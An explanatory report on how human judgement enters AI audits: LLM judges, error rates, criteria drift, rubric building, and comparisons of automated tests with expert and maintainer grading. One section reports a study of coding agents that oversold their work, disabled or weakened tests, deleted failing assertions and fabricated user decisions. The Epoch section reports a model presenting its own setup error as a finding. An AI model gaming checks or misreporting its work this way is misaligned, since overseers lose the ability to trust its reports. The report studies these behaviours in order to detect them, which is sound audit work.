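# Human-in-the-loop auditing of AI systems: where people's judgement enters an evaluation and what it adds to automated checks

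## What is a human-in-the-loop audit?

A human-in-the-loop audit is an examination of an AI system in which software scores most of the system's outputs and people step in at chosen points. They decide what counts as a failure, label some of the outputs themselves, settle doubtful cases and take responsibility for the result. A customer-service chatbot can hold far more conversations than any team could read, so auditors use software to score most of them. But the software makes mistakes, and auditors can't tell how many without checking some of its scores by hand.

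### What makes it an audit

The term "audit" came to AI from accounting and quality management. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines an audit in its ISO 9000 standard as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining evidence and judging how far something meets set criteria. The European Union Agency for Railways reproduces this definition in its glossary entry *Audit*. Writers on AI have kept most of it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes an audit as an independent, evidence-based evaluation against predefined standards, regulations or ethical guidelines. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues describe an audit as a qualified party's examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance about them. They use "evaluation" more broadly for any activity that measures or characterises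 a system, whether or not it leads to assurance.

These definitions all treat an audit as a systematic examination of an AI system against stated criteria, ending in a conclusion that someone is accountable for. This report uses the term in that sense. The auditor is the person or organisation accountable for the conclusion. A reviewer reads outputs and labels or grades them, and may have no say in the conclusion.

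Under ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), whoever runs the audit programme first defines the objectives, scope and criteria and makes a team leader responsible for the audit. The team then collects and verifies information, generates findings, determines conclusions and writes a report. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes a dispute that shows why the criteria should come before the evidence. It concerned COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk that a defendant in the US justice system will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compared false alarms across racial groups and argued that the tool discriminated against Black defendants. The developer answered that the tool met a different standard of fairness, calibration, under which a given score means the same risk in every group. Both sides used the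 same underlying data but different criteria, and further analysis of the data could not have settled which criterion to use.

Definitions of an audit differ on how independent the auditors must be. The notes to ISO 9000 accept internal audits, provided that the auditors are not responsible for what they examine. Brundage and colleagues want third parties with deep access to non-public information. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, take aerospace as their model. Their model requires external auditors, a traceable process that follows a standard, and evidence from the same level as the fault, so a suspected fault of the whole system calls for a test of the whole system. They observe that work labelled "AI audit" often lacks independent oversight. Independence greatly affects how far an outsider should trust the conclusion, but it has less effect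 on where human judgement enters, because internal and external auditors face the same outputs and the same imperfect software.

### Benchmarks, monitoring and approval

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every evaluation objective. The practitioners' guide *AI Evals* illustrates why with an agent that cancels customers' orders. Its owner needs to know whether the agent picks the right order and whether it waits for the cancellation to go through before telling the customer. A high score on a public test of science questions or command-line tasks is little evidence of either, because the test has no access to the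 shop's systems. A benchmark score can still serve as evidence in an audit once somebody has argued that it is relevant to one of the audit's criteria.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines monitoring as any type of measurement, potentially continuous, of a system that is at least partly in operation. Monitoring can go on indefinitely, whereas an audit ends with a conclusion about a particular version or period. The two can support each other, and Brundage and colleagues want monitoring to catch changes that might invalidate an earlier audit's findings. Vadlamani and colleagues go further and propose turning auditing itself into continuous statistical monitoring of whether a system stays within stated limits. People would still have to set those limits and take responsibility for the verdict, so the proposal arguably changes the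 timing of an audit more than its nature.

The phrase "human in the loop" also often refers to a person who approves individual decisions before they take effect. For example, a shop might require a supervisor to confirm every large refund that its AI assistant proposes. The supervisor decides whether to pay each refund, while an auditor examines many cases to learn how often the system goes wrong. The auditor treats the supervisor as part of that system, so the audit should reveal whether the supervisor simply approves everything. Vadlamani and colleagues treat examining how people understand, trust and respond to a model's recommendations as a separate type of audit, which they consider especially hard because no good benchmarks for it exist.

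### What software can check

*Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, treats a check as automated when no human directly judges whether the particular output being scored is correct. People may have written the test or the grading instructions beforehand.

The simplest automated check is an exact rule or a unit test, a small program that tests one condition. It can check whether a refund exceeded $100 or whether the assistant verified the customer's identity first, but it can't interpret meaning, so a search for the words "refund approved" will miss "you'll have your money by Friday". A trained classifier is a model fitted to examples that people have sorted into categories. It detects language that resembles its examples, such as insults or threats, and tends to miss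 kinds of failure that the examples didn't include.

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade another system's output. It can apply written criteria to free text and handle paraphrase and context, but it can draw only on its prompt and its training. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) studied the method systematically in an early paper, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, because rules and word-overlap measures could not score open-ended chatbot answers without a reference answer. They had judges pick the better of two answers, score one answer alone, or grade an answer against a reference solution. In an audit against a policy, the judge usually scores one answer alone using a rubric, which is the set of written criteria that a judge or human reviewer grades by.

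A judge that sees only the text it is given may lack the information it needs. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the company behind the Claude models, separates the transcript, which is the full record of what an agent read, wrote and did during a task, from the outcome. An agent may end its transcript by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds that the text may also lack relevant facts, such as current prescribing information for a drug. The survey covers newer judges that can query a database, run code or look up a document before deciding. These judges have more evidence to use, provided that somebody has given them access to the right sources.

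Anthropic advises using exact checks where possible, LLM judges where necessary, and human graders judiciously for validation. But the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in its guidance that automating an evaluation shifts it towards whatever a machine can readily score, and that evaluators may lose sight of what they cared about.

### Where people enter

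People can enter an audit at six points: setting the criteria, writing test cases, labelling a sample, reviewing flagged items, adjudicating disagreements, and drawing the conclusion. These are easiest to see by following one output through the audit. Suppose an electronics shop runs a support assistant, and a customer writes that she dropped her phone. The assistant verifies her identity, opens a repair ticket, and wrongly tells her that the shop will take care of it under her warranty, which excludes accidental damage.

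People did some of the work before the conversation took place. They set the criteria, deciding that promising cover the warranty does not give is a violation even when the assistant is polite and the customer is satisfied. They may also have written test cases, which are invented conversations meant to probe the assistant, because a log contains only what customers happened to ask. A tester who thought of dropped phones could have caught the fault before it affected any customer.

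Then the automated checks run. The conversation passes the rule about identity and the rule that a ticket must exist, and a classifier finds no abusive language. The LLM judge, whose rubric includes the warranty terms, flags the reply as an unsupported promise, so the conversation goes to a reviewer. This is escalation, in which a rule sends an item to a person, or to a more expert person, because the first verdict is not enough.

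Auditors can also draw a sample from the whole log, including conversations the judge didn't flag, and have reviewers label every item in it. This looks much like reviewing flags to the person doing it, but reviewing flags only shows whether those flags are correct. Only a sample that includes unflagged conversations can show what the judge missed.

Two reviewers read the phone conversation and disagree about whether "take care of it" is a promise or a courtesy that commits the shop to nothing. Adjudication settles the disagreement with a further decision, perhaps by someone on the warranty team. The adjudicator rules that a customer would reasonably rely on the sentence, so the conversation is recorded as a violation.

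Human judgement enters last at the conclusion. A count of violations is not enough to determine whether the assistant is fit to stay in service, whether the shop should fix one type of reply, or whether the evidence is too thin to support either conclusion, so the auditor has to decide and sign the decision.

### Ten thousand conversations

In this example, the assistant's log contains 10,000 conversations, and 800 of them (8%) break policy. An LLM judge reads the whole log. It flags 80% of the violations and wrongly flags 6% of the 9,200 acceptable conversations.

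| | Breaks policy | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge flags it | 640 | 552 | 1,192 |
| Judge passes it | 160 | 8,648 | 8,808 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the true share of outputs that are failures, which in this table is 800 of 10,000, or 8%. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that a check flags, here 640 of 800, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs that the check wrongly flags, here 552 of 9,200, or 6%. Sorting the conversations into the two columns requires a reference label for each one, meaning the label treated as correct when measuring the accuracy of a judge or reviewer. In practice, people assign these labels, and they make errors too.

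The judge's raw rate, the share of conversations that it flags, mixes these quantities together:

raw rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate
= 0.08 × 0.80 + 0.92 × 0.06 = 0.064 + 0.0552 = 0.1192

An auditor who reported 11.9% as the violation rate would overstate the true figure by about half, because 552 of the 1,192 flags are false alarms and the judge missed only 160 violations.

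The judge's output doesn't show this, because the auditor sees only the 1,192 flags and not which conversations actually broke policy. A flawless judge would produce that count if 11.9% of conversations broke policy. A judge with 60% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate would produce it if about 18.5% did. A judge that wrongly flags 11.9% of what it reads would produce it from a log with no violations at all. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes the general point that raw judge scores are biased estimates of a model's accuracy.

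The raw rate from an LLM judge can be too high or too low, depending on how common violations are. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the prevalence at which the error changes sign in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. (They treat "correct" as the positive class, so what they call specificity is sensitivity in the support example.) For this judge, the false alarms and misses cancel when prevalence is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.20), or about 23%. Below that, the raw rate is too high, as it is here. Above it, the raw rate is too low. For example, if 40% of the conversations broke policy, the judge would flag only 35.6%. An auditor therefore cannot assume that the raw rate is too high and adjust it downward.

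Auditors need human labels from both rows of the table to measure the size of the error. If reviewers read only the 1,192 flagged conversations, they will find the 552 false alarms but miss the 160 violations among the 8,808 that passed, about one in 55. This is why the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. With labels from both rows, an auditor can estimate the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate and use them to correct the raw figure.

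A single accuracy figure is a poor measure of the judge. This judge gives the right verdict on 9,288 of the 10,000 conversations (92.9%), but a program that passed every conversation without reading any would be right on 9,200 (92%).

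## Who decides what to test and what counts as a failure?

The electronics shop's 8% violation rate depends on someone's decision that an unsupported warranty promise breaks policy. If the shop had counted only false promises of a refund, the same 10,000 conversations would have given a different rate and a different accuracy for the judge. The choice of test cases matters as much, because an assistant can only fail a test that someone thought of or a customer happened to pose. Although the auditor in principle settles both before grading starts, people revise their criteria once they read outputs, and language models now write many of the first drafts.

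### Criteria change as people grade

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) report running into this problem while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automated checks. A language model reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. The model then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as short programs or as prompts for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the developer marks a sample of outputs good or bad, and for each criterion EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches those marks.

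Nine practitioners who had built products with language models used the tool for up to 40 minutes each while thinking aloud. Most kept the task the researchers supplied, which used 100 tweets. GPT-3.5 Turbo had to pick out up to three well-known people or things in each tweet, describe each one in a sentence, and leave out hashtags.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants started with a rule that everything the model extracted had to be a proper noun, but after reading more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of it was. Another had to decide whether an output that listed "Nike" broke the hashtag rule when the tweet contained only "#Nike". "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said.

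Shankar and colleagues use the term "criteria drift" for a circular problem in grading: people need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria by grading outputs. Nobody can therefore finish a rubric in advance. A written criterion covers the cases its author had in mind, and a language model will produce others. The reviewer has to decide how to grade each new case, and that decision may change the correct label for outputs already graded. One participant twice marked an output bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades. Labels given for that reason are consistent with each other but no longer match what the person wants.

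Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled if people had graded for longer than 40 minutes. They compare graders to courts, which keep interpreting the law as new cases arrive, and note that any change to the prompt or model produces new outputs to judge. Their study can't show whether they are right, because nobody graded for long enough, and nine people working mostly on one task are weak evidence that complete criteria are impossible. But an auditor only needs the weaker claim that a first draft of the criteria will contain mistakes that only the outputs reveal.

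In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024), five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used such services each wrote criteria for three tasks, first from the prompt alone and then after reading three models' answers. Five language models did the same. Every group kept producing criteria after seeing the answers. One dietitian added a ban on the paleo diet and carb cycling because an answer had recommended them. Before seeing the answers, the dietitians wrote no criteria about how understandable an answer should be. Afterwards, they wrote an average of 4.2 each.

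In the same results, experts, lay users and models all shifted their criteria after reading the answers, towards features the answers happened to have, such as bullet points and an encouraging tone. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether some of this drift is overfitting. A rubric based entirely on one model's outputs may reward that model's habits and miss whatever it always leaves out. It therefore seems wise to write criteria first, revise them after reading outputs, and keep both versions, so that the auditor can check whether each change responds to a real failure or to something that merely came to look normal.

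Drifting standards also make it hard to tell whether a system has improved. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) adjusts for this by having people rate the same control idea in two waves. For each participant, the researchers subtract the change in the control's rating from the second-wave ratings of AI-generated ideas. An auditor could do something similar by mixing a few old outputs into each new batch.

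### Writing a rubric with a model's help

In 2026, researchers who studied 8,600 real sessions of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software for a user, made repeated revision part of their method. They first read individual sessions and chose two behaviours to measure. An agent is "overselling" when it reports its work as more complete or better tested than the transcript supports. It is engaged in "monitor evasion" when it weakens a check on its own work without permission, for example by disabling a test or skipping a required review. The researchers then built a rubric for each behaviour:

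1. They gave Anthropic's Claude Fable a plain description of the behaviour, some finished rubrics for unrelated behaviours, and annotated transcripts that contained the behaviour.
2. The model drafted a definition, a decision procedure, worked examples and an output format, which let the judge mark a verdict as a "tough call" or a case as "severe". The researchers reviewed the draft and rewrote it by hand where necessary.
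3. They ran the rubric on 100 randomly chosen sessions, spot-checked the cases that the judge called severe, compared its verdicts with a small set of hand labels, and rewrote the rubric again.
4. After several rounds, they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol challenge every severe flag. It wrote the best case that the behaviour was absent and then decided whether the flag should stand. The researchers read the disagreements and changed the rubric once more.

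The finished rubrics contain many rulings that would be hard to think of without reading transcripts. An agent may fix a faulty test if the test can still catch the error, but deleting the assertion that failed counts as evasion. A later apology doesn't cancel a false claim. An honest mistake is never rated severe, but fabrication can be. In one worked example, an agent asked its user sixteen questions through a broken tool, got only empty replies, and recorded a specific decision by the user for each question. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes similar repairs to the evaluation rules for a deployed educational product, where a rule against excessive praise had relied on only counting phrases.

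The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of the sessions from a public dataset and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%. False alarms are a serious problem at such low rates. If 2% of sessions contain a behaviour, a judge that catches every case but wrongly flags 2% of the other sessions will raise about as many false alarms as true ones. This is why the researchers concentrated on severe flags. A verifier that reads only those flags can remove false alarms but can't recover severe cases that the judge missed. To find those, people have to read sessions that the judge didn't flag.

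The researchers also decided not to measure laziness, because it was hard to prove from a transcript that an agent had neglected to do something. Ease of scoring thus helped determine what they counted as a failure, an effect the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns about.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested one way for models to revise a rubric without people, and fixed their hypotheses in advance. Five judge models scored the same outputs, and one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrote the rubric clauses on which the judges disagreed most, without seeing any human labels. On a set of news summaries, the new rubric raised agreement among the judges by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement with human experts did not detectably change (a difference of −0.007, 95%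 interval −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and ordinary dialogue, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the criteria Han and Kim had set.

The judges in the news test had come to agree on a reading of the rubric, but that reading was no closer to the experts' reading. Disagreement among judges may still help an auditor find an unclear clause, but whoever is responsible for the criteria has to decide what the clause should mean.

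Even a clear criterion has no effect if the judge ignores it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a different work from the 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues, reports a test of this on 1,000 medical conversations. The researchers reversed the meaning of the criterion and left the conversation and the answer unchanged. A judge that followed the criterion would have reversed its verdict every time, but the verdict changed in only 16.8% of the pairs involving Gemma and 32.2% of those involving LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but a great many would have to be faulty to explain results this poor. An auditor can run the same test on a few items before trusting a new rubric.

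### Models that propose tests

Rubrics can only be applied to existing outputs, so for rare or new situations somebody has to write inputs that will produce outputs to grade. In 2022 Ribeiro and Lundberg built AdaTest, which splits this work between a person and a language model. The person starts with a few tests on a topic, the model proposes similar ones, and the tool runs these on the system under audit. The person discards invalid tests, marks the others pass or fail, and sorts them into topics. The model bases its next proposals on those choices and on how the system behaved, so the search can move towards areas where the system fails.

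Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, thought this loop gave people too little control because users couldn't tell what the model treated as "similar". Their version, AdaTest++, lets people request tests in plain language, shows topics as a tree with counts of passes and failures, and adds a "not sure" label. It also has five fill-in prompts, which the team wrote after watching six researchers with long experience of algorithmic harms carry out audits.

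Six practitioners at a technology company then used AdaTest++ for 30 minutes each. Three looked for identity-related bias in a Microsoft classifier that labels text as positive, negative or neutral. The other three looked for false answers from a question-answering bot that ran on GPT-3.

| Average per person | Sentiment classifier | Question-answering bot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Failing tests saved | 27.6 | 19.6 |
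| Failing tests that the person wrote unaided | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| Passing tests saved | 24.0 | 21.3 |
| Tests marked "not sure" | 1.6 | 6.3 |

Participants found an average of 0.83 failures a minute. Earlier AdaTest studies reported between 0.6 and 2, in easier conditions where users received a specific topic and some starting tests. These figures are not evidence that the new controls made people faster, and the study did not test a model searching alone.

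It does show that the model wrote most of the failing tests, while people mostly chose where to look for failures. One participant saw a children's maths textbook nearby and tried arithmetic questions. Another noticed that the classifier wrongly labelled explanations of stigmatised situations as negative, and looked for the same error in other topics. The "not sure" labels also revealed gaps in the criteria. For example, it isn't obvious whether a sentence about a single mother working to support her children is positive or neutral.

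Some participants showed confirmation bias. Two who suspected that the bot couldn't do arithmetic didn't save the tests it passed. Failures collected this way can prove that a weakness exists, but they can't show how common it is.

In *LLMAuditor*, Amirizaniani, Yao and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce the human work by having people validate the instructions for writing tests instead of every test. One model writes five variants of a question. The variants must be relevant (they keep the original intent and have a similar correct answer) and diverse (none are near-duplicates). A second model then answers them, and if its answers conflict, it may be unreliable on that question.

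Two raters needed four rounds to apply these criteria consistently. They replaced a seven-point relevance scale with three levels described in words, and clarified what made a group of variants diverse. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance, rose from 0.46 to 0.69 for relevance and from 0.62 to 0.90 for diversity. The team then revised the instructions to the model over three rounds. The share of variants with at least medium relevance rose from 53% to 62% and then 78%, and the team accepted the last version despite having set a minimum of 80%.

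Amirizaniani and colleagues applied LLMAuditor to TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 factual questions. It found 331 failures for Falcon 7B, 316 for Llama 2 and 278 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, while a person using AdaTest++ found 340, 371 and 314. Similar totals don't show that the two methods flagged the same questions, though the researchers take them as a sign of reliability. The methods also counted failures differently. LLMAuditor counted a question as a failure if a classifier labelled any of the five answers false, whereas the AdaTest++ figures came from one annotator's labels.

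The claim that the variants were more diverse also conflicts with the paper's own data. On three measures of dissimilarity, LLMAuditor's variants scored between 0.15 and 0.30, while those from two simpler methods scored between 0.71 and 0.89. The human-approved instructions therefore produced less varied questions, perhaps because the raters gave close paraphrases the top mark for relevance.

Both tools date from the years of GPT-3 and Llama 2. Since then, researchers have had models draft criteria as well as tests. *RubricCraft* (2026) automates the process Shankar and colleagues observed, but derives criteria from the points where several attempts at a task diverge instead of from a user's grades. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds criteria during a model's training as new errors emerge, including some against gaming the grader by listing too many things.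 Auditors can also draw on records of real use. The coding-agent researchers chose real sessions partly to avoid models recognising that they are being evaluated.

### What people add, and which people

Shankar and colleagues give one measure of what people add by choosing the criteria. They compared EvalGen, which uses human-chosen criteria, with SPADE, an automated system that picks its own. When the task was writing product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs and SPADE's nine caught 49%, both with a false-positive rate of 39%. On a medical task both systems caught 33%, EvalGen with three checks and SPADE with five. The researchers both chose the criteria and labelled the outputs, so the criteria were bound to suit the labels. In an audit, that fit is partly intended, because the checks should reflect the standard of whoever is responsible for the conclusion.

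Rubrics that models write alone tend to miss requirements that experts consider too obvious to state. *RubricBench* (2026) describes a task that couldn't be done as requested. The human rubric required the answer to say so, while the model's rubric checked for things like specific software libraries. The best method, which started from general criteria that people had selected, recovered 53.8% of the human criteria. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), reports that model-written rubrics also tend to favour format and length over feasibility and safety, and that giving models more computation doesn't remove this tendency. Szymanski and colleagues found that, after reading answers, people asked for what was missing or needed correcting, while models mostly described what was there.

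Newer models may narrow this gap, and people don't have to write every rubric from scratch. In *RubricRAG* (2026), models working without examples failed to reproduce the detailed clinical criteria in human rubrics. They came closest when they could look up human rubrics for similar questions.

The strongest objection to having people choose the tests is that they write few of them, and that the tests reflect who wrote them. The six AdaTest++ users created 27 topics of their own and only two overlapped, so a different six would probably have found different failures. One remedy is to recruit people the system affects. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) argues from case studies that ordinary users can detect harms that other kinds of audit struggle to find, because they bring lived experience and knowledge of the setting. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged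 Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) adds that some behaviour arises, or looks harmful, only in contexts of use that experts may not anticipate. At least three of the four user-led audits in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) led to some change or intervention, though four cases can't show how often users' complaints have no effect.

In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 45 such users, all students at a US university, to look for harmful results from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The students filed 164 reports. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until a comparison with "Indian people" showed that the Pakistani images were of much worse quality. A tester with no connection to either country might not have thought to compare them.

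But the students' reports clustered too. Of the 205 tags that named an affected group, 37% were for race and 32% for gender, and no report combined, say, education with disability. The students had seen examples from expert audits, and those who viewed many examples often submitted close variations on them. In an earlier pilot with 11 members of the public, most drew on their own experience only after the researchers told them to. Recruiting a more varied group therefore won't broaden an audit much if the instructions and examples lead everyone to look for the same things.

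Somebody also has to decide which reports to accept. Deng and colleagues asked 84 online workers whether they could understand why each reporter saw harm, and on average about 80% said they could. In a few cases, however, everyone on the research team understood the harm but most of the workers did not. Deng and colleagues suspect that few of the workers belonged to the same groups as these reporters. Deciding by majority vote can therefore exclude the reports that auditors recruited affected users to provide, so somebody should read the rejected reports before dropping them.

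## What do people catch that automated checks miss?

Once someone has set the criteria, software can apply them to every output at little cost. Paying people to grade as well makes sense only if their verdicts differ from the software's and are better. The most direct way to find out is to have both grade the same outputs. Programming is a demanding test because the automated check runs the code instead of estimating its quality from how it reads.

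### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. An AI agent receives a problem report and the project's code, then writes a change meant to fix the problem. An automated grader then runs unit tests on the result. In a working project, a maintainer (someone who looks after the code) would read the change and decide whether to merge it into the project.

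In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared these two verdicts. It recruited four active maintainers of projects in the benchmark, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's problems. Of the changes, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each change or asked for more work and gave a main reason. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written the changes.

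METR also gave the maintainers 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already merged. They accepted only about 68% of these, so a refusal doesn't prove that a change is bad. Much of the disagreement was over finishing touches, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes as at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable. METR therefore treated 68% as the ceiling and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scores 50%.

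On this adjusted scale, the models' average score from maintainers was 24.2 percentage points below their score from the tests (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps are enough to work out the underlying averages. If *g* is the percentage of attempts that pass the tests and *m* is the percentage that maintainers would merge, then:

g − m = 34.9
g − m / 0.68 = 24.2

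For every 100 problems, the agents passed the tests on about 58 (*g*) and satisfied a maintainer on about 23 (*m*), or 33 after the adjustment. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even allowing for noise in their decisions.

Maintainers refused some changes for poor code quality, such as verbosity or ignoring the project's conventions. They refused others because the change didn't fix the reported problem or broke something elsewhere that the tests didn't cover. Their reasons also show differences between models that a pass rate doesn't. Maintainers accepted hardly any more changes from Claude Opus 4 than from the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's failures were due to code quality alone. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Claude models of its time.

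METR told maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. But each agent had a single attempt and could not respond to comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their work until a maintainer is satisfied. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, which would raise the 68% ceiling and make the adjusted gap look too large. If the true ceiling were 60%, the gap would be about 20 points.

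The tests could also err by failing changes that a maintainer would accept. METR used the 31 failed changes to check for this and found it on one of 27 problems. With so small a sample, the true rate could be as high as 19%, although correcting for the observed rate barely changed the results.

The models in the study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the 24-point gap is not an estimate for current agents. The gap appeared to widen by 9.6 points a year, but when METR kept only the models that were the best at their release, the trend fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. These results are too uncertain to show whether the gap is narrowing as models improve. The study does show that changes commonly passed every test but were still unusable.

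### Work that software can't easily grade

More recent evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that gives models tasks from its own staff's work and grades the results by hand. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. If a human had submitted work of that standard, Epoch would have rejected or sent back every task.

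An automated check could easily overlook one of the failures. GPT-6 Astra gave other models too few tokens (the units of text models process) in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The experiment had run and the report contained a finding, but a reader had to notice that the finding came from a setup mistake. In another task, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart too crowded to communicate effectively.

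Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a November round with six newer models, none of which met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, but hand grading put GPT-6.2 Astra at 65% and Fable 5.2 17 points higher. A month earlier, GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index and Fable 5.1 was below it, yet the two tied when people graded their work, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

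Epoch's results are weaker evidence about graders than METR's, because the index and the hand grading cover different tasks. Fable 5.2 may simply be better at Epoch's kind of work, and an automated grader might have detected that too. Epoch's sample is also small (the October round had 11 tasks) and comes from a single employer. The results are still good evidence that two systems with the same benchmark score can differ a great deal at a particular job, which matters to anyone commissioning an audit.

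*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) used hand grading on a much larger scale. Its 47 experts wrote 413 questions about business decisions in Europe, drawing on cases they had worked on. Each question came with a checklist of 5 to 10 things that a good answer must do. Two experts graded each answer without knowing which model wrote it, which took more than 4,000 hours in total. For 33 questions, the experts also graded an answer by the question's author, again without knowing its source.

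| Average result | Expert answers (33 questions) | Claude Fable 5 (413 questions) |
|---|---:|---:|
| General rubric, out of 5 | 4.33 | 4.14 |
| Checklist items met | 94.9% | 61.9% |
| Questions solved | 92.4% | 56.9% |

Fable 5, the strongest of the six models tested, came close to the experts on the general rubric, which covered qualities such as sound reasoning and clear communication. The gap was far larger on the checklists. An answer could be well argued and well organised yet leave out a step that someone with experience of the situation would consider essential. The question-writing process probably exaggerates this gap, because the experts had to rewrite each question until an automated grader found that a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the question's checklist. Evaluators also ranked answers to the same question rather differently, so any one person's grade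 is limited evidence.

### Choosing between research proposals

In EuroExec, experts could write down what a good answer needed. That is harder for the task in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which showed models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal experienced researchers would prefer. The aim was to measure progress towards automating safety research, which requires models to do well at work whose quality is hard to verify.

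To obtain usable labels, Baig and colleagues had researchers discuss their disagreements and revise their scores, and kept only labels that the researchers gave with strong confidence. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that an experienced researcher would match the labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time.

With 92 pairs, a model guessing at random would score between about 40% and 60% in 95 tests out of 100. Fable 5's score is at the edge of that range. The difference between 60% and 77% is harder to explain by chance.

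A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance to think. The reader estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable used few tokens and could not search the web. The reference labels also record only which proposal experts preferred, and nobody carried out both projects to see which taught more. The test shows that models don't yet share the experts' taste, but it can't show whether that taste is good because it treats the experts' preferences as the correct answers.

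*SoundnessBench* (2026) examines a more definite question, whether a research proposal is methodologically sound. It compares LLM judges against two sets of labels for the same 327 proposals, one derived from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and one from experts who read only the proposals. With an ordinary prompt, the judges caught 35% of the unsound proposals under either set of labels. With a stricter prompt, they caught about 85%, but they were not much better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. Under the experts' labels, their macro F1, an overall score that gives equal weight to sound and unsound proposals, rose only from 48.7% to 56.6%, which suggests that they also rejected many sound proposals.

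### When the check itself is wrong

When a person and a test disagree, the test may be the one at fault. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro to developers as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, and in eight months the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In 2026 the company audited the benchmark and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and describes four kinds of flaw:

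- Some tests insist on details of the solution that the instructions never mention, so correct work fails.
- Some instructions leave out a requirement that the hidden tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer.
- Some tests check too little, so incomplete work passes.
- Some instructions point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

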